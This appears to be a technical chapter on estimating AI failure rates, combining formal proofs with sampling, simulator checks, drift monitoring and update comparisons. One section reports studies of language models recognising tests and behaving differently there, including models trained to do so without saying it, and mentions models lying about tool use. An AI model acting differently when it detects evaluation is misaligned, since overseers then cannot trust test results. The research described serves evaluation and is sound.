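Suppose a verifier proves that 98 per cent of use is safe and leaves 2 per cent unproved. If 2,995 tests in the unproved region all pass, q is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, and p is below 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. Plain sampling would need about 150,000 failure-free tests for the same bound, 50 times as many. When there are no unsafe boxes, testing only the unproved region reduces the number of tests by a factor of 1/v.

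The tests must follow the profile within the unproved region. The tester can draw inputs from the whole profile and discard those in safe boxes, which takes about 150,000 draws to keep 2,995. Only the kept inputs have to be run and judged. The tester can also pick an unproved box in proportion to its share of use and then draw an input from the profile within it.

The bound of 0.00002 depends on several assumptions:

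- The written requirement covers every failure that matters.
- The proofs are correct, and they hold for the deployed network as well as for the verifier's copy of it.
- The unproved region makes up no more than 2 per cent of use, including any inputs outside the verifier's outermost box.
- The tests are independent draws from the profile within that region.
- The oracle catches every failure.
- The tester fixes the region and the number of tests in advance, and nobody changes the system afterwards.

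The 2 per cent may be an estimate. If it comes from 10,000 independent records, its 95 per cent upper bound is about 2.2 per cent, which raises the bound on p to 0.000022. Either bound could be wrong, so the guaranteed combined confidence falls to 90 per cent.

A failure-free sample is unlikely if the network fails somewhere. After an hour of splitting, most of the remaining boxes straddle the border between passing and failing inputs, and the exact rates for the three ACAS Xu networks imply that between a third and a half of the inputs in those boxes fail. The 2 per cent example is realistic for a network that meets its requirement almost everywhere but whose output limits are too wide to prove it.

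If there are failures, sampling the unproved region still gives a precise estimate, with a standard error of v√(q(1 − q)/n). For network 4,3 after an hour, v is 0.0063 and q is about 0.49, so 100 tests give a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. Plain sampling would need about 140,000 tests for the same precision.

The saving matters most when each test is slow or expensive, for example because it has to run on the aircraft's own hardware. If a test is one run of a small network, 150,000 tests take seconds and the proof saves almost no time. For a limit of one failure in a billion, though, a proof that leaves 2 per cent unproved reduces the number of tests from 3 billion to 60 million.

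The number of tests falls only in proportion to v, the unproved share of use, so splitting for long is rarely worthwhile. Suppose one minute of splitting leaves 2 per cent of use unproved in a network with five inputs. Reducing that to 1 per cent would take about 15 more minutes and save about 1,500 tests. If those tests would take less than 15 minutes to run, the tester should stop splitting and start sampling.

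### Estimating failure rates cell by cell

Box-splitting is impractical for photographs, which have thousands of pixels, and nobody can write a formula that determines which photographs show a dog. For such classifiers, Dong and colleagues propose a model that divides the input space into very small cells and estimates most of their failure rates by sampling. The failure probability is again Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of use in cell i and pᵢ is the failure rate there. Their example uses points in a unit square, each belonging to one of two classes.

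1. Choose cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right label. The researchers estimated the maximum size from the distance between the closest points of different classes. This gave cells with sides of 0.004, or 62,500 in all.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation.
3. Decide each cell's right label. A recorded point supplies it if there is one. An empty cell gets the label that the network itself gives most often to random inputs from that cell. Cells that contain points of both classes count as always failing.
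4. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and count how many get the wrong label.
5. Combine the estimates. If V stands for the variance of an estimate, the variance of the total is

Σ [ pᵢ² V(wᵢ) + wᵢ² V(pᵢ) + V(wᵢ) V(pᵢ) ]

A verifier can replace some of the sampling in step 4. If it proves part of a cell safe, the cell's failure rate is at most the share of its inputs left unproved. (The paper gives the proved share instead, which appears to be a slip.)

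The model rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The right label is stable over some minimum distance, which existing data reveal | New data may include closer pairs with different labels |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers often collect equal numbers from each class |
| All inputs in a cell have the same right label | A border between classes may run through the cell |
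| In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | If it is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote makes its errors count as correct |
| Inputs are spread evenly within each cell | Lighting, for example, may favour one part of the cell |
| All the estimates of shares and failure rates are independent | Neighbouring shares of use come from the same records |

In the two-dimensional example, the model estimated a failure probability of 0.0049, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound that also rounds to 0.0049. But the network's error on separate test data was 0.018, nearly four times the bound. If the data follow the profile, as the model assumes, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same failure probability. The test set had only 500 points, but if the true rate were 0.0049, only about one in 1,000 test sets of that size would show an error of 0.018 or more.

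The low estimate is more likely to come from the way Dong and colleagues label empty cells than from the network's robustness, which is their explanation. Even 10,000 data points would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty, and in those cells they treat the network's own majority vote as the correct label. Two further examples fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error was almost ten times the estimated failure probability (0.080 against 0.0083), while with dense data it was only 1.5 times the estimate (0.0079 against 0.0052).

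The upper bound is also too close to the estimate. The gap is what results from using the published variance, 0.000004, as a standard deviation. Taking the square root first would raise the bound to 0.0088, still less than half the test error. Even that bound is probably too low, because the shares of use are not independent. The bumps in the density estimate have a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells, so each recorded point raises the shares of many neighbouring cells together.

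Images have too many cells to examine them all. The researchers therefore compressed each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those, and examined only a random selection of small regions around decoded versions of the pictures. They used multilevel splitting to estimate the failure rate in each region, which took 0.4 seconds for handwritten digits and 6.7 seconds for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This version needs a seventh assumption, that the choice of regions causes nearly all the uncertainty.

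The image version also appears to count the profile twice. It selects pictures from a data set that is already supposed to follow the profile, then weights each one by its estimated density. If a data set contains two kinds of picture, and one is three times as common as the other and has three times the estimated density, the common kind makes up 75 per cent of the data set but gets 90 per cent of the total weight. Rare kinds of picture, where failures may be more common, therefore get too little weight.

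The results depend heavily on the random changes made to each picture. For CIFAR-10, training on deliberately altered pictures nearly doubled the network's test error, from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent, but lowered its estimated failure probability. This training improves the network only if the pictures users send vary as the model assumes. The model's results on these data sets are better evidence of how a network reacts to small disturbances than of how often it fails in use.

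### Gaps between the proof and the system

A correct proof holds only under its assumptions, many of which testers can check. Maria Christakis, Peter Müller and Valentin Wüstholz applied this idea to ordinary programs in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (2012). Program verifiers often take shortcuts, such as assuming that a sum never exceeds the largest number the computer can store. The researchers wrote these assumptions into the program so that other tools could generate tests for whatever the verifier had not fully proved. In their experiments, combining the two methods found more errors and proved more properties than verification or testing alone.

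For a neural network, one such assumption is that the written requirement covers everything that matters. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one requirement for the rocket controller is that if the rocket is tilting by 6 to 20 degrees and turning further, at least one of two corrections must point the right way. A controller that always kept a side thruster at full power could meet this requirement. Proofs of robustness have a similar weakness. They show only that small changes to an input don't change the label, so a classifier that labels everything a dog is perfectly robust, as Dong and colleagues note.

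To look for missing requirements, the tester can draw inputs from the whole profile, including the safe boxes, and have people or an independent rule judge the results. A failure in a safe box means a requirement is missing or some other assumption is false. If 3,000 such tests all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that failures of this kind affect at most 0.001 of use. These tests can reveal a serious omission, but they can't confirm the bound of 0.00002 in the earlier example, which is one-fiftieth as large.

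Proofs also assume that inputs stay within certain ranges. A dirty camera or a faulty speed sensor may produce values outside them, so the tester has to add the share of such inputs to the bound. That share is fairly easy to measure, because a program can compare recorded sensor readings with the assumed ranges without any labels. Supporting a bound of 0.00002 on it would take about 150,000 independent readings, all within range.

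Formal verification can also miss rounding errors, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors in their probability calculations to later work. The deployed network may also round differently from the verifier's copy. The tester can run both versions on the same inputs and record the largest difference between their outputs. If that difference is 0.001, proving that the output stays at least 0.01 inside its limit leaves a reasonable margin, though the tests can't rule out a larger difference.

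Davis and colleagues proved that the box-splitting method in VERAPAK, a verifier, always finishes and that the new boxes fill the original one without overlapping. The proof uses exact numbers and assumes that a sorting function from an outside library works correctly. They then ran the actual code, including the sorting step, on 100,000 randomly altered boxes and found no violations.

Their tests allowed for rounding with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, so new boxes that missed almost 0.01 per cent of the original volume could still pass. If inputs in use were spread evenly over that volume, the chance of one falling in the missed part could be almost five times the bound of 0.00002. The work also covers only the splitting of boxes, so the programs that decide whether a box is safe need separate checks.

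The largest gap is usually between the network and the system that contains it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human supervisors, and that there is still no rigorous method for turning evidence about a network into a claim about the system. The unit of measurement can also change, since engineers count failures per request for a system that responds to separate requests, but failures per hour for one that runs continuously. A controller that takes ten readings a second and fails on 2 in every 100,000 produces a wrong output about 0.7 times an hour.

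Whether those errors cause an accident depends partly on how they are spread over time. Successive readings are usually similar, so a system that enters a failing region may produce several wrong outputs in a row. This can be much more dangerous than a single wrong output. The network's outputs also affect its later inputs, because an aircraft that turns encounters different traffic. Testers therefore need to run complete missions, in simulation and in the real world, and count accidents as well as wrong outputs.

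### Large language models

As of 2026, verification covers almost none of what people do with a large language model, partly because it needs so much memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that standard methods must fit a network's weights and the matrices that describe its output limits into the memory of one graphics processor. They halved the memory needed for a network with one very wide hidden layer by dividing the weights and matrices between two processors. But in a network with six layers, this forced the method to use interval arithmetic for part of the calculation, which made some output limits looser by more than 700, though still valid. Dividing only the weights saved less memory but left the limits unchanged, and they used this approach to complete a proof for an image classifier far smaller than a leading language model.

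The size of the input space would remain a problem even with more memory. A language model represents each token by thousands of numbers, so a box around a one-word prompt already has thousands of dimensions. Published proofs for transformers, the type of network behind language models, have mostly covered small text classifiers and changes to a word or two. For a general-purpose model, v is practically 1, so sampling only the unproved region saves almost nothing.

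Developers can still prove properties of the ordinary code around the model. If a billing assistant can issue refunds only through a function with a proved limit of £50 per customer, it can't refund a customer more than that, whatever text the model produces. The proof doesn't cover wrong advice about a bill, so testers have to sample conversations to estimate how often the assistant gives it.

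## Checking that test results carry over to use

A tester can follow a sampling plan exactly and still get a wrong estimate of the system's failure probability in use. A driving simulator may differ from real roads, users may start asking different questions, and the developer may replace the model. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Confidence bounds don't account for any of these problems, because they cover only random sampling error.

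### Simulators that differ from the road

In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. The tester estimates the failure probability twice with the same formula, once from real tests (p̂ᵣ) and once from simulated ones (p̂ₛ). The simulator passes if

P(|p̂ₛ − p̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the tolerance and 1 − α is the required confidence.

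In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95 per cent. The variances of the two estimates add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2000) = 0.0088

If the true rates equaled the observed rates, two new samples of these sizes would have only a 0.83 probability of agreeing within 2 points, so the simulator fails.

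The disagreement has three parts:

p̂ₛ − p̂ᵣ = (p̂ₛ − pₛ) + (pₛ − pᵣ) + (pᵣ − p̂ᵣ)

The first and last are sampling errors, and the middle one is the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the first. In the example, the tester doubles the runs to 4,000 and sees 102 near-misses, and the probability of agreement rises to 0.91. Most of that rise comes from a chance increase in the simulated rate to 2.55 per cent. If the rate had stayed at 2.25 per cent, the probability would have been 0.84, and even endless simulation would have raised it only to 0.85, because the 500 road scenarios cause 86 per cent of the variance. The tester then improves the simulator, which produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and just passes.

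Passing this check adds less than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues go on to run 50,000 simulated scenarios and record 1,415 near-misses, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.7 to 3.0 per cent for the near-miss rate in the simulator. To make a claim about the road, the tester has to add the tolerance of 2 points, which raises the upper limit to 5.0 per cent. The 500 road scenarios had already given that limit, so the simulation did not lower it. Anyone who adjusts a simulator until it matches those 500 scenarios also fits it to the chance variation in them, so the final check needs fresh road data.

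A small sample of real scenarios can't show whether a simulator reproduces rare failures. If the car fails on the road once in 10,000 scenarios, 500 road scenarios will contain no failure 95 per cent of the time. A simulator that can never produce the failure will then match the road results perfectly. But seeing no failures in 500 scenarios shows only that the failure rate on the road is below 0.6 per cent, 60 times the true rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a failed check as good evidence that the simulator or the sample is wrong, but they don't consider a passed check enough to trust a simulator. They would combine it with evidence about the physical models and the quality of development, and they leave the Bayesian argument for doing so to later work. They also advise repeating the check after release, when more road data come in.

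The simulator and the road may also have the same failure rate but different failures. To check, the tester can try to reproduce each of the 17 real near-misses in the simulator. If the simulator reproduces all 17, it misses fewer than about 16 per cent of such events, with 95 per cent confidence. If it reproduces only ten, the other seven show which parts of it need work. Missing a real hazard is worse than simulating an impossible failure, because it can kill somebody rather than waste an engineer's time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't yet treat the two errors differently.

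### Changes in use

Monitoring the live inputs needs no labels, only a program that sorts them into strata. The billing tests assumed that 90 per cent of conversations are routine, 9 per cent are disputes and 1 per cent concern fraud. Suppose that 10,000 live conversations turn out to include 8,600, 1,200 and 200 of these. The usual measure of the mismatch is

Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

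The test statistic is 218 here. If the mix of inputs had not changed, it would exceed 6.0 only 5 per cent of the time. With the same model and the same failure rate in each stratum, the new mix raises the overall failure probability from 0.47 to 0.73 per cent.

Large logs also make trivial changes look significant. Live counts of 9,100, 800 and 100 give a mismatch of 12, but the failure probability falls by only 4 per cent of its value. After an alarm, the tester should therefore multiply each stratum's change in share by its failure rate, add up the results, and act on the total. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold too. A weekly check gives two or three false alarms a year at the 5 per cent level, but only one in about 19 years at the 0.1 per cent level.

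Reweighting is enough if only the shares have changed. With the Neyman allocation of 1,000 tests, the new shares raise the standard error from 0.0014 to 0.0017, which is a small price for not testing again. Other changes need more work:

| Change | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Known strata become more or less common | Shares in the log move | Reweight the old results |
| Inputs change within a stratum | A classifier can tell live inputs from test inputs | Run new tests in that stratum |
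| A new kind of input appears | More inputs fit no stratum, or readings leave the tested range | Add a stratum and test it |
| The right answer changes, for example after a new refund policy | None in the inputs; checks of live answers find more errors | Grade the stored answers again under the new rule |

For the second row, the tester trains a simple classifier to tell test inputs from live ones in the same stratum, then tries it on inputs not used in training. If the two kinds don't differ, it will be right about half the time. With 1,000 new inputs of each kind, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55 per cent is a clear sign of change. New tests are needed to find out whether the change affects failures.

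A physical system can check its operating conditions while it runs, as the parking system of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance does. They also use decision trees to revise the limits of the system's design domain, the conditions it is designed to handle, when simulated drives show that the car is unsafe within those limits. Outside this domain, the failure rate measured in testing no longer applies, and a cautious system would stop or hand over control.

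*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested how well failure rates on older public conversations predict those in real use. Five OpenAI models wrote new final answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from April 2023 to May 2024, well before the models were released. A language model checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure, and the researchers compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private records of real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real use.

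This accuracy is surprisingly good for inputs two or three years old. It is enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to check closely whether a system meets a limit. Because a prediction could be off by a factor of 11, a tester would want a predicted failure rate below one in 11,000 before accepting that the system meets a limit of one in 1,000.

For six kinds of failure connected with agents, such as lying about the use of tools, the average prediction error was about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few huge misses probably account for most of that average, because nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages. Reweighting can't make short chats represent long tasks with tools, so these failures need new tests.

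### Changes to the system

After a model update, the tester can keep the inputs, their labels and most of the operational profile, because these describe the users, not the model. People may find new uses for a more capable model, so the tester should monitor the profile. Proofs about ordinary code around the model also still hold if that code and its assumptions are unchanged. The tester can't assume that the old failure rate still holds, because retraining may change the answer to any input.

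A developer may argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, which had a good record. Let d be the share of inputs on which the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Then

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

The tester can bound d, the probability that only the new version fails on an input, by running both versions on the same random inputs. If 3,000 inputs produce no such failure, d is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. But if the new version passes all 3,000, that result alone shows with the same confidence that its failure probability is below 0.001, and the old version's record adds nothing to it. For rare failures, a "no worse than before" argument therefore needs grounds beyond the comparison.

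One ground for applying earlier test results to an updated system is that the update can affect only a small, known part of it. Another is a record of similar updates. If the same process has produced 20 updates and none raised the failure rate, a tester with no other information might put the chance that the next one won't raise it at 21/22, or about 95 per cent. This record counts only if the developer measured the failure rate after each update.

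Suppose a tester is 95 per cent sure that the old version's failure probability was below 0.0001, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The tester can then be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version's failure probability is also below 0.0001. If conservative Bayesian inference starts from this prior belief, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the new version's failure probability is below 0.001 takes 1,344 failure-free tests, compared with 2,995 without the prior belief.

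When failures are more common, a paired comparison works well without such arguments. Suppose both versions are run on the same 10,000 inputs, and 30 inputs make only the old version fail while 15 make only the new one fail. The failure rate has then fallen by 0.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.07. Somebody should still read the 15 new failures, because one of them may be much more harmful than any of the old version's failures. If the output is random, running the old version twice on the same inputs shows how many disagreements to expect from chance.

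Before a release, OpenAI uses the new model to replay recent conversations and see how it responds and how often it misbehaves, according to the company's *Deployment Simulation*. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a trial on four GPT-5 models with roughly 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use.

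*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the replays with prompts chosen to be challenging. Among 13 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of more than 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 and the challenging prompts for seven, which is no better than chance. The replays' advantage over assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one was less clear. They came closer in eight cases out of 11, which would happen by luck about 11 per cent of the time. Replays also test only the next answer, not how users would have responded to it, so they can miss mistakes that build up over a long task.

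A tester who rents a model over the internet may not hear about an update. Running the same inputs every day, with enough repeat runs to measure pass rates, can reveal that the model has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

Every estimate so far assumes that the system responds to a test input as it would to the same input in use. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its test inputs and never fails on those. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only 600 of them show how it behaves in use, so the bound on the failure probability is 0.005 instead of 0.001. If the model recognises the inputs on which it would otherwise fail, even those 600 tests give no bound on the failure probability in use.

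Testing more samples reduces the sampling error, but not the gap between the failure rates in tests and in use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The scores depend partly on which model produced the transcripts. Every model rated Claude's real conversations as less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini, and a poor mix of transcripts could change the ranking of models.

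Asking a model whether it is being tested may also prompt it to say yes, so researchers look for internal signs as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal values of all six models studied. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal values into text. The text showed signs that Claude identified the situation as a test on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of the time in a test for destructive actions, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Claude almost never mentioned this in its answers. The translations are sometimes wrong, so Anthropic looks for independent confirmation before relying on them.

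A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, and the evidence on whether its behaviour changes is mixed. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* reports that Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real will follow. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the gap in compliance exceeded 1 per cent for only five of 25 models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

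A gap of 1 percentage point would hardly matter for a benchmark score of 80 per cent, but it would invalidate a claim that a model fails at most once in 1,000 uses. A "modest" gap is therefore reassuring only for common failures.

Test results may not carry over to use if a model mentions being tested much more often in tests than in live traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in the two settings for most of its safety tests, but not for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Developers sometimes discard results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often said it was being tested.

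However, the absence of any mention of testing in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it behaves the same way in use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to use a harmless coding habit more in tests than in ordinary work. When the researchers removed every mention of testing from the first model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained. In the second, smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave differently in tests, the result shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often it does.

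The best remedy is to make test inputs that the model can't tell from live ones, because then it can't treat the two differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) checks this by showing a model pairs of transcripts, which can include real coding sessions, and asking which is more likely to be a test. In OpenAI's trial, models judged that they were being tested about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and far more often in traditional tests. If a tester can't make a test realistic enough, the results are evidence about how the model behaves under test and should be reported as such.

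### Test items seen in training

A model may also do too well on a test because it has met the questions before. If it saw a share c of them in training and now gets those right, and its true accuracy is a, its expected score is

c + (1 − c)a

A model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent will score 76 per cent if it has already seen a fifth of the questions and answers all of those correctly. Seeing a fraction c of the questions multiplies the measured failure rate by 1 − c, so a model that has seen half the test appears to fail half as often as it really does.

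This can happen without any intent to cheat, since public questions spread across the web and end up in training data. Developers may also misreport what they trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic corrected this in the card's changelog, reporting that it had also trained on the public test puzzles. It also replaced a figure showing scores on those puzzles with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

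To check whether a model was trained on the test questions, the tester can write new questions of the same kind and compare failure rates. If the model fails on 24 per cent of 1,000 old questions and 30 per cent of 500 new ones, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. The new questions may just be harder, so the tester can also run an older model that can't have been trained on either set. If that model fails equally often on both sets, the newer one was probably trained on some of the old questions.

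Inputs drawn from recent use avoid most of the problem, provided that nobody trains on them first. Companies often use the same logs for training and testing, so they should set the test records aside before training starts. They should also keep all of a customer's conversations in either the training set or the test set, because two complaints about the same bill can be nearly identical.

### Updating the estimate from live data

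Once a system is in use, the tester can draw a random sample of its real outputs and have people check them. The inputs that produced these outputs follow the current usage profile by definition, and if the sample is drawn after the model has responded, there is no test for the model to detect. Complaints are a poor substitute, because users report only the failures they notice.

The tester should compare live results with those from before release before pooling them. Suppose that 3,000 tests before release produced no failures and 3,000 live checks produce eight. Pooling gives a failure rate of 0.13 per cent. But if the true rate were the same in both sets, the chance that all eight failures would fall in the live set would be only 1 in 256. The tester should therefore use the live rate, 0.27 per cent, and find out which of the assumptions does not hold.

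A car can collect such data before anyone depends on it. In shadow mode, a new detector runs on real roads and people or other systems check its output, but it has no control over the car. Herd and colleagues update a separate estimate for each situation from data of this kind. With s people detected and f missed, the estimated detection rate is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The 5 detections and 17 misses in fog at dawn or dusk give an estimated detection rate of 25 per cent. If shadow mode added 22 detections and 18 misses, the estimate would rise to 28/64, or 44 per cent. The formula includes one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss, which matter only when data are scarce. For example, the test set contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the formula gives an estimate of 33 per cent instead of zero.

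When the car can't identify the situation with certainty, the method divides each observation between the possibilities. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a failure happened in rain and a 20 per cent chance that it happened in dry weather, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry-weather count.

Estimates for rare situations are very sensitive to wrong labels. Herd and colleagues had 4,242 observations from clear days, with a detection rate of 65 per cent. If the car mislabelled 1 per cent of these as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would rise from 25 to about 51 per cent, and the extra observations would make it look more certain. Somebody should therefore check by hand that new records belong to a rare situation before using them to raise its estimate.
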